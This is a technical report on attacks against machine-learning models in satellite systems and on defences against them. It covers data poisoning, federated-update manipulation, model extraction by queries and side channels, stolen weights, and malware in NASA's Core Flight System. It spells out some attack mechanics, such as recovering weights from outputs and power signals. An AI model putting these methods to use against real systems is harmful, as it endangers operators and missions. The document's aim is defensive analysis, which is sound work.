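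Monthly retraining makes a model vulnerable to slow manipulation. Suppose the voltage in the earlier example falls by 0.1 V a month, either because the battery is failing or because someone is forging the readings. Each new model learns the latest value as normal, so the gap between forecast and reading never comes near 1.0 V. After 15 months the voltage has reached 26.5 V, the level of the fault, without triggering an alarm. Comparing new telemetry with the first months of the mission or with a fixed limit would reveal the decline.

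Alcarria and colleagues designed their monitor for accuracy, not security, but two of its features offer some protection against poisoning. It discards extreme readings before each round of training, which would remove crudely poisoned data but not a trigger within the normal range. It also limits changes in the threshold to 5% a month, so an attacker feeding it erratic data to make it less sensitive would need 15 months to double the threshold.

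In tests without an attack, the monitor found 41% of the events in one ESA mission and 62% in another. An operator who discovers that it missed a fault therefore has little reason to suspect poisoning. To notice a backdoor from missed faults alone, the operator would have to see that the same pattern came before many of them.

### Satellites that share model updates

In federated learning, each satellite trains its own copy of a model and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator combines these updates and sends the improved model back to the satellites. This can save downlink capacity, and it lets operators cooperate without sharing their data. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) describes its results on decentralised training in space as preliminary. The coordinator cannot inspect the training data, which is a security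 problem. Kotowski and colleagues give federated learning as one reason an auditor may have only the finished model to examine.

If K satellites send updates u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>K</sub>, the simplest rule is to average them:

w<sub>new</sub> = w + (1/K) · Σ u<sub>k</sub>

A single dishonest participant can move this average as far as it likes. Suppose ten satellites report changes to one weight. Nine honest ones send values between 0.08 and 0.12, which add up to 0.90, and the tenth sends −2.0. The average is −0.11, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. If the attacker can estimate what the others will send, it can choose the result. For example, it can send 4.1 to make the average 0.5.

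Robust averaging limits the influence of any one participant. With honest values of 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12, the common methods give these results:

| Method | Change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.11 |
| Cap each update at ±0.2, then average | 0.07 |
| Drop the highest and lowest, then average | 0.0975 |
| Median | 0.10 |

These rules limit the damage but do not eliminate it. If the attacker sends 0.08 instead of −2.0, the value looks like one from an honest satellite, and the average without the extremes is 0.0975. This shift is tiny, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and across millions of weights, so the changes can add up as they do in an evasion attack. Several dishonest participants can also defeat a rule that drops only one value at each end, and if they form a majority, they control the median.

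Robust averaging can also exclude uncompromised satellites whose data differ from the rest of the fleet's. A satellite in a polar orbit images far more ice than the others, so its updates to a cloud detector may look like outliers. Dropping them would deprive the shared model of the examples it needs to tell ice from cloud. Robust averaging also conflicts with privacy, because a coordinator that receives only an encrypted total cannot identify which update is extreme. For a fleet with one owner, it is probably sensible to give the coordinator access to every update and to test each new model on a fixed set of difficult images before any satellite uses it.

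### Records, versions and rollback

Nobody can reliably find an unknown trigger in a finished model, so much of the protection has to come earlier. SPARTA also favors early protection, because poisoned models are so hard to repair. It recommends checking the data before training and repeating earlier tests on each new version of the model. The repeated tests would catch general damage but not a dormant backdoor.

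Weber and Franke, in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* (2024), consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data. They therefore suggest storing a hash of each dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, where people with access to the data cannot reach it. Before training, operators hash the dataset again and compare the result with the stored hash. This detects only changes made after the original hash was computed. Forged signals of the kind used in the *Firefly* experiment would be false before hashing and would pass the check, so operators also need to authenticate the data at the source. They also need to protect the training program and its settings, since malicious software changed a model's learning rate in one experiment on a NASA simulator.

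Weber and Franke also advise against letting operational systems learn continuously without supervision, and recommend that operators collect the new data, check them, and then retrain under controlled conditions. For models that predict numbers, they suggest TRIM, which trains on the examples with the smallest errors on the assumption that poisoned examples have larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test TRIM, but their results cast doubt on whether it would work against backdoors in forecasting models. Their models soon predicted the poisoned stretches as accurately as the clean ones, and two defences that relied on differences in error gave no benefit.

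If prevention fails, operators can return to an earlier version of the model, provided they have kept one and know which versions are clean. Suppose a team retrains a monitor at the end of every month and discovers in August that someone tampered with the data for March. If each version started from the weights of the one before, every version since March may be compromised. The team has to go back to the February version, which was trained on none of the data from the last five months, and retrain it on the data that still seem trustworthy. To do this, the team needs a record of the data, code, settings and starting version used for each model. Weber and Franke recommend a similar inventory for software components, so that operators can quickly find out whether a compromised component affects them.

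Restoring an earlier version of a model is harder on a satellite. A spare copy of a network as small as CloudScout needs little protected memory, but the forecasting network from ESA's competition would need about 51 MB at four bytes per weight, ten times ESA's limit for Φ-sat-1. If a satellite trains its own model, the ground team may not have a copy of the latest version to examine. It would be prudent to keep the launch version in onboard memory that the training program cannot overwrite, and to let operators restore it with a short command.

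## Copying a satellite's model: queries, side channels and stolen files

Hashes and rollback protect a model from tampering but not from copying. An attacker can copy a model by querying it and recording the answers, by measuring signals that leak from the chip it runs on, or by stealing the file that holds its weights. Peled and colleagues' catalogue of public satellite incidents lists no confirmed case of a copied satellite model, but copying leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never notice.

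The closest documented example is the replica of CloudScout used to design the painted cloud pattern. Its builders trained it from published details, without stealing anything.

### Recovering a simple model exactly

Tramèr and colleagues found, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), that a model's answers can reveal its weights. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the total into a probability:

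p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·x + β)</sup>)

Here w·x is short for w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>. The attacker can undo the conversion by calculating the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each query now gives one linear equation in d weights and one constant, β, so d + 1 queries are enough. Suppose a model takes two telemetry readings and returns the probability of a fault. When both inputs are 0, it returns 0.269, which gives log-odds of −1, so β is −1. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, it returns 0.731. The log-odds are now +1, so the first weight is 2. When the first input is 0 and the second is 1, it returns 0.119. The log-odds are −2, so the second weight is −1. The attacker has copied the whole model with three queries. Random inputs also work with high probability, according to *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020).

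Rounding the model's answers protects it only a little. If the model rounds to one decimal place, it returns 0.3 and 0.7, and the attacker calculates the first weight as 1.69 instead of 2. Further queries would reduce the error.

Returning only a label, "fault" or "no fault", is a better defence. The attacker then has to search for the point where the label changes, which is where w·x + β = 0. In the example, a first input of 0 gives "no fault" and 1 gives "fault", so the attacker tries 0.5 and keeps halving the interval that contains the change. About ten queries locate it to within 0.001. The attacker then knows that the first weight is −2 times β, but not how large either number is, because weights of 20 and −10 with a constant of −10 would produce the same labels. An attacker who only wants to copy the decisions doesn't need to know their size. Weber and Franke report that the attacks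 by Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries without confidence scores.

### Training a copy of a deep network

For a deep network, an attacker usually trains a surrogate instead of solving for the weights. If f is the target, g the surrogate and v the surrogate's weights, training on n queries minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(g(x<sub>i</sub>, v), f(x<sub>i</sub>, w))

This is the ordinary training loss with the target's answers in place of correct labels, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Because the surrogate learns from those answers, it needs many more images to learn where the threshold lies if the target hides its probabilities and returns only labels. A probability of 0.55 shows that an image is close to the threshold, while the label "cloudy" could mean 0.51 or 0.99.

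*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have data similar to the target model's training data from those who must generate inputs and improve them using the model's answers. Suitable data are easy to find for Earth observation. For example, CloudScout's developers trained it on Sentinel-2 images, which anyone can download.

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish an accurate copy, which does the task well, from a faithful one, which gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. Two cloud detectors can both be 92% accurate and still disagree on up to 16% of images if their errors fall on different images. An accurate copy is enough for a competitor who wants a working product, but someone planning an evasion attack needs a faithful one, because the attack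 exploits the original's particular mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues argue that training on query results can never produce a perfectly faithful copy.

An attacker can recover a network's weights directly from its outputs, at least if the network is small. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The network's output therefore follows straight lines with kinks where units switch on or off. For example, the output of a network that computes 3 · max(0, 2x − 1) is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the kink gives the ratio between the unit's weight and its constant, and the change in slope gives the product of the two weights, 2 × 3. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but both versions of the network behave identically.

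In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this principle to copy a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights. The attack took under an hour and about three million (2<sup>21.5</sup>) queries. On every possible input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2<sup>−25</sup>, or about 0.00000003.

Sending the same number of queries to a model in orbit would be impractical. CloudScout would need more than eleven days to process them, and the attacker would have to upload over two terabytes of image tiles, even at one byte per value. The uplink is so slow that ESA limited CloudScout's entire neural network to 5 MB.

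### Who can query a satellite's model

To copy a model by querying it, an attacker first needs a way to submit inputs and see the outputs. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, suggest a diagnostic or maintenance port intended for remote monitoring and updates. They point out that anyone who can already send commands has little reason to copy the model this way, because altering or deleting it is quicker and does more damage. This is convincing if the attacker wants sabotage, but less so if they want to hide a site from a satellite for years, because a changed model could reveal the intrusion.

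An attacker can also obtain an onboard model's outputs without querying it. ESA plans to give Φsat-2 users both the calibrated images and the applications' outputs, which an attacker could use as training pairs for a surrogate model. The attacker could not choose the inputs, and some applications return a processed image instead of a score, but the attacker would not need to break into any system. Releasing the data also helps outsiders find errors, which is probably more valuable to an experimental mission than secrecy. An operator whose model protects something valuable might decide differently.

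In principle, an attacker could also query the model through the satellite's camera, by laying out a pattern on the ground and checking the public archive to see whether the cloud filter discarded the scene. This gives at most one answer per pass, and real clouds would spoil many of the answers, so it is better suited to testing a finished attack than to copying a network.

Models on the ground are easier to reach. Weber and Franke consider the most likely attackers to be insiders who can use an AI system but have no access to the mission data behind it. Outsiders would first have to break into the network, unless the operator offers the model as a public service. Weber and Franke recommend limiting how many queries each user can make. At 100 queries a day, which may be enough for normal work, copying a large network with three million queries would take more than 80 years. But a logistic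 model of 50 telemetry channels takes only 51 queries to copy, so an insider could do it in a day. Query limits therefore protect large networks much better than small models, which are also the easiest to fit on a satellite.

### Reading a model from the chip's emissions

A chip uses slightly more current when more of its bits change, and the changing current creates an electromagnetic field that a probe can pick up. An attacker can get information from this field, or from the chip's power consumption or timing, each of which is called a side channel. Researchers first used side channels in the 1990s to attack the secret keys in smartcards, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024). To copy a neural network, the attacker needs its architecture (the type, size and order of its layers) and then its weights.

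Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered model architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks. They removed the board's cooling fan and heat sink, scanned the chip in a 10 × 10 grid to find the strongest signal, and recorded the signal there while the target model ran. They also ran their own models on the board, recording signals for up to 5,530 possible settings per layer and choosing the setting whose signal best matched the target's. Working one layer at a time keeps the search manageable, because the possibilities add up across layers instead of multiplying.

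In tests on 18 real vision models, the attack recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings. Fourteen models had no errors, and the mistakes in the others were small, such as a layer with 963 units instead of 965. Recovering one layer takes about three hours, so a 28-layer model would take three and a half days and the largest, with 242 layers, about a month.

The 99.91% figure does not cover how the layers connect. In all but one of these models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier ones, and the signal does not show which ones. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They found a way to check the guess for layers that add their inputs, but it requires setting some of the target's weights to zero, and it fails for layers that join their inputs end to end. They did not recover any weights.

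Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, did recover weights, from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with graphics processors. Their attack assumes that the architecture is already known. It relies on the fact that a chip can't calculate a weighted sum in one step, but builds it up from partial sums:

s<sub>j</sub> = s<sub>j−1</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

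If the attacker knows the input x<sub>j</sub> and the previous sum, they can use each guess for the weight w<sub>j</sub> to predict the next sum, and therefore how many bits will change in the chip. Suppose the previous sum is 4, or 0100 in binary, and the weight is either 1 or 2.

| Input | Bits that change if the weight is 1 | Bits that change if the weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0100 → 0111) | 3 (0100 → 1010) |
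| 1 | 1 (0100 → 0101) | 1 (0100 → 0110) |
| 4 | 2 (0100 → 1000) | 1 (0100 → 1100) |

If the signal is strong for the first input and equally weak for the other two, the weight is probably 2. On a real chip, thousands of other calculations obscure this difference, so the attacker has to record millions of runs and find the guess whose predictions correlate best with the signal. Once the attacker knows one weight, they can calculate the partial sum and go on to the next weight.

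| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Recordings needed | up to 20 million | up to 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to calculate each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

Horvath and colleagues attacked a version of EfficientNet, a common image network, that they had filled with random weights instead of training. It has millions of weights, so they recovered only a small part. On the Jetson Nano, recovering the rest would mainly require more computing power. At six minutes per weight, a network with a million weights would take over 11 years, or about four days if a thousand processors shared the work. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for this, but that a state or a well-funded company would have them.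 On the Orin Nano, the deeper layers are harder to recover because the chip combines four weights in each step, which leaves more than four billion possible combinations. Feeding in zeros for three of the four inputs would avoid this, but nobody has yet shown that an attacker can do so deep inside a network.

One of the two experiments recovered architectures and the other recovered weights, but they used different chips, so together they do not demonstrate a complete attack. An earlier attack identified architectures on the Jetson Nano, but according to Kurian and colleagues it only works for models the attacker already knows.

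### Why ground duplicates are the likelier target

The clearest link between this research and flight hardware is Intel's Movidius line, which includes the chip on Φ-sat-1. Kurian and colleagues list three attacks on a later Movidius product, the Neural Compute Stick 2. One used timing to recognise common architectures, and another used electromagnetic signals to recover a few weights of a very simple type of network. The third recovered weights with a cold boot attack, which reads what remains in a memory chip shortly after the power goes off. Satellites have also carried computers from Nvidia's Jetson range, but results from one board do not automatically apply to another. The two boards that Horvath and colleagues tested leaked at different places, and an attacker has to study an identical board first.

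These electromagnetic side-channel attacks are not practical against a satellite in orbit. The probe has to sit next to the chip, usually with the heat sink removed, while the model runs repeatedly on known inputs. The magnetic field of such a small source weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so moving the probe from a millimetre to a metre away would make the signal about a billion times weaker. To place the probe close enough, another spacecraft would have to dock with the satellite and open it.

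All of this is much easier on the ground. Developers often keep a working replica of the satellite's computer, like the one used to check the marine anomaly software for Φsat-2, and it may hold the same weights as the satellite. Such a board can spend years in laboratories and at contractors' sites, with less protection than the spacecraft. The flight board also passes through several companies before launch, but someone would probably notice if an attacker removed its heat sink for ten days.

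Anyone with a replica on a bench may also be able to read the model file from its storage, which takes minutes instead of weeks. Side channels therefore matter mainly when the owner has encrypted the file. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chip must decrypt them to use them. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a related attack that reconstructs a network from its pattern of memory accesses, even on a secure accelerator with encrypted data.

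Nvidia responded to Horvath and colleagues by recommending that users prevent physical access. Shielding and added noise also make the signal harder to read. Shuffling the order of the multiplications is more effective because the attacker no longer knows which weight the chip is using when, but it slows the model down. Horvath and colleagues suggest a method with less overhead for 16-bit networks. If the chip starts each sum from the layer's constant instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the constant and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to more than four billion. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding protection to existing Edge TPUs. For a satellite, it may be enough to keep the real weights off replicas until the final tests. Engineers can check power consumption, timing and most of the software with a dummy network of the same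 size.

### Stolen files

Stealing the file gives an attacker an exact copy without any queries or measurements. It is also probably the easiest route, because a mission has many copies of the file and only one is in space. The company that trains a model has a copy, and the satellite's builder, the test laboratory, the control centre and every backup server may have one too. The files are also small. CloudScout's 2.1 MB file would fit in an e-mail, and the 51 MB forecasting network from ESA's competition would fit on a memory stick.

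Thummala and colleagues consider insiders at the organisation that owns or develops the spacecraft the most likely source of white-box access. Insiders may leak a model for money, and outsiders can reach it through weaknesses in suppliers' and operators' computer systems. If the developers load a finished model before launch, an attacker doesn't need access to the uplink. Shigol and colleagues add that commercial competitors might want a proprietary model.

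Attackers can also copy a model during an update. If an operator sends a new network to a satellite without encrypting it, anyone who can record the transmission obtains the file. Du and colleagues propose updating cloud detectors by sending only the 1% of weights that change. This would give an eavesdropper very little unless the original network was public or already stolen, but the method is designed to save transmission time and does not replace encryption.

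A satellite that runs applications from several developers also has to keep them from reading one another's models. The operating system normally prevents this, but *DeepSteal* (2021) describes an attack that bypasses this protection by exploiting a hardware fault called rowhammer. The attacker's program reads some rows of memory so often that it disturbs neighbouring rows, and uses this effect to obtain information about the model weights stored in memory. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same computer, and the memory must be vulnerable to rowhammer.

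### From a copy to an attack on the original

Copying a model harms its owner commercially, because collecting and labelling the training data usually costs far more than making the copy. Weber and Franke describe models used in space missions as intellectual capital that gives their owner an advantage over competitors. A copy can also reveal something about the training data. Weber and Franke are especially concerned about records of past incidents, which could show attackers where a spacecraft is weak.

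The second harm is to the mission. An attacker with an exact copy has white-box access and can calculate evasion inputs as described earlier. More importantly, the attacker can test thousands of these inputs in private and use only the one that works, whereas each failed attempt on the original could be logged.

An attack can transfer even if the surrogate is not exact. In the earlier example of a linear cloud detector with 100 weights, changing every input by 0.02 added 0.2 to a clear image's score of −0.15 and made it count as cloudy. Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate with the wrong sign for ten weights. Ninety changes now push the score up and ten push it down, adding a total of 0.16. The score becomes 0.01, so the attack still works. With 20 wrong signs, the total is 0.12 and the attack fails, but it would succeed if each input changed by slightly more than 0.025. If the surrogate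 has a fraction q of the signs right, the attack keeps a fraction 2q − 1 of its effect on the score.

*DeepSteal* describes attacks prepared on a surrogate as highly transferable, but how often they transfer depends on the two models, their training data and the kind of attack. The researchers measured the painted cloud pattern's 81% success rate only on the replica for which they had designed it, so the figure does not show how often the pattern would work on another model. If it transferred in only half of the successful cases, it would still hide a site about 40% of the time, but the attacker would have to paint several square kilometres to find out whether it worked. An attacker who can change the data itself can accept a lower transfer rate, because repeated attempts cost much less.

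Copying one spacecraft's model could also help an attacker against others. Thummala and colleagues point out that spacecraft software used to be so specialised that an attack on one spacecraft was unlikely to work on another. Now developers often train models for standard tasks on similar data and use shared flight software, and NASA may publish trained models for its own framework. An attacker doesn't need to steal a model that is already public. For example, an attacker could use DINO, the public model that Lupu and colleagues' network imitates, as a rough surrogate, but it is unknown whether an attack on DINO would transfer to the flown network.

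### Protecting the model

Encryption is the obvious way to protect a model file, in storage and on its way to the satellite. The satellite needs to decrypt a small network only once, at startup, which uses little power. Protecting the key is harder. If a ground replica uses the same key as the satellite, whoever steals the replica may be able to read the satellite's updates too, so each computer should have its own key. Encryption that also detects tampering will reject a file if radiation has flipped even one bit, so the satellite needs error correction or a spare copy.

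Secure boot mainly prevents tampering. It checks a digital signature on each piece of software when the computer starts and refuses to run anything the owner has not signed. If the check includes the model file, an attacker can't replace the weights in storage, but signing doesn't stop them from reading the file. Secure boot helps with secrecy only indirectly, by keeping out unauthorised software that might read the key or the decrypted weights from memory.

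Weber and Franke also recommend that models return only their decision, without a confidence score, but some of the best ways to find faults rely on those scores. Without them, the SpIRIT team would have learned much less from checking its cloud detector against weather data. A sensible compromise is to send the scores to the operator over an encrypted link and leave them out of anything that other users receive. Hiding the scores gives little protection, however, if the model file is easy to steal, so developers of a safety-critical model should test it against attackers who know all its weights.

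A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was stolen. In one common type, which works much like a backdoor, the owner trains the model to give chosen answers to a secret set of inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. If a cloud detector has 20 such images and an unrelated model has an even chance of matching each answer, the chance that the unrelated model matches all 20 is about one in a million. The test works best on stolen files, because a surrogate trained on ordinary queries may never learn the secret answers.

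Watermarks have two further drawbacks for satellites. The owner must query a suspected copy to test it, and a competitor's model in orbit is as hard for the owner to reach as for an attacker. The watermark is also a hidden response that the developer has planted, so anyone who later searches the model for backdoors might find it and would have to establish that it is harmless. The owner should therefore tell the operator about the watermark, but then the operator must also keep it secret.

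## Malicious software on the flight computer: the NASA Core Flight System experiment

An attacker who can run a program on the spacecraft's computer can make a model fail without having a copy of it, by changing the model's settings or the data that reach it. Thummala and colleagues simulated one attack of each kind using NASA's Core Flight System. Both made their target model useless, but the failures were so obvious that ordinary checks should catch them. An attacker with that much access could also do serious damage without attacking a model.

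### The Core Flight System and its software bus

The Core Flight System (cFS) is an open-source framework for building flight software. *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 NASA missions have used it. One layer hides the differences between operating systems, so the same programs can run on different computers. Above that layer, core services start and stop programs, log events, pass messages, hold configuration tables and keep time (Landau, *cFS Overview*, 2024). Each mission adds its own programs, called apps, for jobs such as running a camera or controlling attitude.

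Apps exchange messages through a service called the software bus. An app labels each message with an ID, such as the one for star-tracker readings, and the bus delivers a copy to every app that has subscribed to that ID. This makes it easy to add a learned model, which can subscribe to camera images and publish its outputs for the attitude control app to use. The bus is the model's cyber-physical interface because it carries both the measurements the model receives and the outputs that move the spacecraft.

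Vanlyssel and colleagues find that cFS treats every app as fully trusted. At startup it loads every app listed in a script without checking a signature. All apps share the same memory and privileges, so a camera app can restart the attitude control app or change the spacecraft's clock. The framework gives each app an identity number but doesn't attach it to messages on the bus, so a receiving app cannot identify the sender. This design is reasonable if one team writes all the software, but less so if some comes from outside suppliers.

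*Silent Subversion*, by members of the same group, describes an experiment that exploited this trust. In NASA's simulator, an app posing as a supplier's harmless component published false star-tracker readings, which the ground software accepted as genuine. Forged messages normally arrive alongside the real ones, so replacing the readings completely also meant disabling the real star tracker.

### OnAIR

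The On-board Artificial Intelligence Research platform, OnAIR, connects cFS to programs written in Python, the language of most machine-learning tools. *OnAIR* (Gizzi, Chase and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of plug-in that researchers can write for the platform: those that interpret telemetry, learn from it, make plans or choose actions.

NASA describes OnAIR as a tool for exploring autonomy in simulation, but in 2024 it also ran for four days on a payload attached to the International Space Station. It read 40 telemetry values every four seconds and passed them through a Kalman filter, which predicts each value from its past and measures the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. OnAIR wrote the results to a file and did not control anything.

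Earlier work by the OnAIR team shows that success in simulation does not guarantee success on real flight data. *The On-board AI Research Platform* (Marshall, 2023) reports that the team's fault-diagnosis program found the root cause in 70% of tests on simulated missions, but never found it on data from the one real rocket flight they tried.

### A learning rate that ruins a velocity predictor

For the first attack, Thummala and colleagues used data from a suborbital flight of New Shepard, Blue Origin's reusable rocket, which had carried landing sensors for NASA. They trained a model to predict one component of the vehicle's change in velocity from the other components and its angles. At each step, training moves the weights w against the gradient of the loss J:

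w<sub>new</sub> = w − η · ∇<sub>w</sub>J

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move in each training step. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts wx, with the loss equal to half the squared error. Each step then multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − ηx². If x is 3 and η is 0.001, the factor is 0.991, so the error slowly shrinks. If η is 0.5, the factor is −3.5, so each step overshoots the correct weight and lands 3.5 times as far away on the other side. After 23 steps the error is over a trillion times larger, and the squared error has grown by a factor of about 10<sup>25</sup>. With several inputs, x² becomes the sum of their squares, so training can fail at a much lower learning rate.

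The malware set η to a value between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. The paper reports these results:

| Learning rate | Mean squared error | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0 | Nominal |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Nominal |
| 0.10 | 1.28 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Nominal |
| 0.50 | 3.46 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Nominal |
| 0.62 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Poisoned |
| 0.80 | 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Poisoned |
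| 0.85 | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Poisoned |
| 0.90 | 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Poisoned |

The "nominal" model is already useless at a rate of 0.05, so the only meaningful comparison is between 0.001 and the other rates. The differences among the larger errors mean little because those errors keep growing, so their size depends on when training stops.

The paper gives no units, but if the velocities were in metres per second, the typical error at a rate of 0.90 would be about 31,000 times the speed of light. Testing this model on a few known examples would reveal the errors before upload, and a simple range check would reject its output in flight.

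Thummala and colleagues call the attack data poisoning, although the malware did not alter any training data. It is poisoning only in the broader sense of corrupting the training process, and it has little in common with planting a hidden trigger. The target was a linear model, whose weights engineers can read, so it was not opaque. The model did not steer anything in the simulation. They warn of missed landings on the assumption that a guidance system would act on the model's predictions unchecked.

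A small error could be more dangerous than a large one because range checks can miss it. DART's receiver error of about 0.6 m/s, for example, would pass most range checks. An attacker could try to use malware to retrain a model to make errors of that size, but the experiment did not test this.

### Noise in Perseverance's landing footage

The second attack used NASA's video of the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing. The researchers took the part in which the rover's navigation system was choosing a safe landing spot, split it into frames, and ran a crater classifier on them. Their malware replaced each pixel value x with a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean x. The typical change is √x, so a pixel with a value of 100 changes by about 10.

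The classifier identified craters with more than 50% confidence in the clean frames but found none in the noisy frames. The paper illustrates this with example frames but does not report the number of frames tested or how often the classifier failed.

The noise was random. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would probably optimise it to be less visible. Poisson noise also occurs naturally in cameras when little light reaches the sensor, so this classifier might fail in dim conditions even without an attacker. Training on noisy copies of images, as CloudScout's developers did, might have made the classifier less fragile.

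The classifier was also a stand-in for the rover's navigation system. The researchers did not test the software that landed Perseverance, so their result doesn't show that noise would have misled it.

### Why an intruder might target the model

Both attacks require a prior break-in. The first requires access to the ground systems and the ability to rewrite the spacecraft's storage, and the second requires malware on the software bus. As with copying a model, anyone who can already command the spacecraft has quicker ways to do damage. So does an intruder who controls only one cFS app, because that app can already restart others and change the clock.

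Tampering with a model may be harder to notice than a false command. If an attacker commands the spacecraft to turn, it makes a manoeuvre that nobody planned. If the same turn comes from a corrupted model, operators may think the model detected something they missed or made an ordinary mistake. If the model is opaque, they have no reasoning to check. Altered weights can also stay in storage after the malware has deleted itself.

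This kind of concealment has been achieved on the ground. *Silent Subversion* cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged hundreds of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing operators normal sensor readings. But neither Stuxnet nor the forged star tracker needed a learned model to hide what it was doing, and the attacks on the velocity predictor and crater classifier were far from subtle. The reply is plausible, but this experiment doesn't support it.

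It would be more convincing on a spacecraft that isolates its programs from one another. An intruder confined to the camera app could not restart the attitude control app, so sending false images to a model might be the only way to influence where the spacecraft points.

### The demonstration on OPS-SAT

A team from the French company Thales has shown that intruders can gain this kind of access on a real satellite. The team attacked OPS-SAT, which ESA let outside teams use to test software in orbit. According to ESA, the team uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a vulnerability, which they later used to reach the control layer, normally off limits to experimenters. From there they replaced a picture from the camera and turned the satellite away from its normal direction.

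Thales (2023) adds that its four researchers could mask chosen areas in the images while hiding their activity from ESA. Masking would have the effect intended for the painted cloud pattern, but without the need to paint several square kilometres. The claim that the researchers could hide their activity is hard to assess because ESA supervised the tests and knew in advance what would happen.

Neither account mentions an attack on a learned model. The demonstration is evidence that software on a satellite can alter the images a model might receive and the attitude a model might control. OPS-SAT ran on a different framework from cFS, but Vanlyssel and colleagues find that other open-source flight software places similar trust in onboard components.

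The team also had advantages that most attackers would lack. ESA gave them information about the satellite's inner workings and let them rehearse on an identical copy on the ground. ESA said that none of its other satellites let outside teams run software on board, but Φsat-2, which launched later, in 2024, also accepts new applications.

Recovery was easy because the whole experiment took place in the satellite's working memory. ESA removed the compromised software by resetting that memory, and also closed the route the team had used. A reset would not repair a model file that an attacker had altered in permanent storage.

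### Signatures and checksums

The obvious improvement to cFS is secure boot, which would allow it to load only signed apps. The signatures should cover the startup script and training settings as well as the model's weights, since changing a single number was enough to ruin the velocity predictor. Thummala and colleagues also warn that malware could drain the spacecraft's power by greatly increasing the number of passes through the training data. Fixed upper limits on the learning rate and the number of passes would block both attacks, provided the malware cannot change the limits too.

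A signature proves who approved a file but not that the file is harmless. An operator might well have signed both the Thales team's upload, which looked innocent, and the rogue app in *Silent Subversion*, which passed integration like any other component. Suppliers often deliver components without their source code, which makes a hidden function even harder to find.

Models that learn in orbit pose another problem, because their weights no longer match the version the ground team signed. The satellite could sign the new weights itself, but malware might cause it to sign bad ones. A safer approach is to treat new weights as provisional until they pass a test on stored examples. This test would block the ruined velocity predictor, but not a backdoor.

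Checking signatures at startup also doesn't detect later changes in memory. NASA's *cFS Catalog* includes an app that checks critical regions of memory and reports unexpected changes to operators. It can use a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. This works well for accidental changes, but an attacker could alter the stored checksum to match the changed contents, especially where all apps share the same memory.

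Remote attestation, in which a device regularly proves to the ground what software it is running, is harder to fool. Ellis, Hitaj and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space*, note that this monitoring must fit within a spacecraft's limited resources, but ground computers can do the demanding analysis. The proof must come from hardware that the apps do not control, or malware could send the expected answer.

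### Separating programs

Marshall explains that cFS launches OnAIR as a separate process, which should keep a faulty plug-in from overwriting the flight software's memory. But OnAIR can call other cFS services through its adapter. If those calls include restarting apps or changing the clock, a compromised plug-in could do considerable damage. Engineers therefore have to limit what a program can request as well as which memory it can reach. For stronger memory separation, Vanlyssel and colleagues cite a project that moved cFS to seL4, an operating-system kernel built for strict isolation.

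The software bus also needs limits. *SpyChain* (2025) proposes that each app declare in advance which messages it will use, and that the system enforce the list. A crater classifier, for example, could read camera images and publish hazard warnings but not send thruster commands. Only the camera app could publish images, which would stop malware in any other app from sending altered images under the camera's ID.

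The prototype in *SpyChain* puts the list inside a single app. This demonstrates the idea, but a malicious app would leave out the check, so the bus has to enforce it. Enforcement also requires identifying which app sent each message. Cryptographic authentication of every message would make this possible, but it takes more computing power than many small satellites can spare.

Models that only give advice can be isolated more simply. Ellis and colleagues describe one-way gateways in industrial plants, which let sensor data out of the control system but normally let no commands back in. A model on the receiving side of such a gateway could read telemetry and report to the ground without being able to move the spacecraft. OnAIR's experiment on the Space Station used its model in much the same way, though the design did not necessarily enforce this restriction.

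### Plausibility checks

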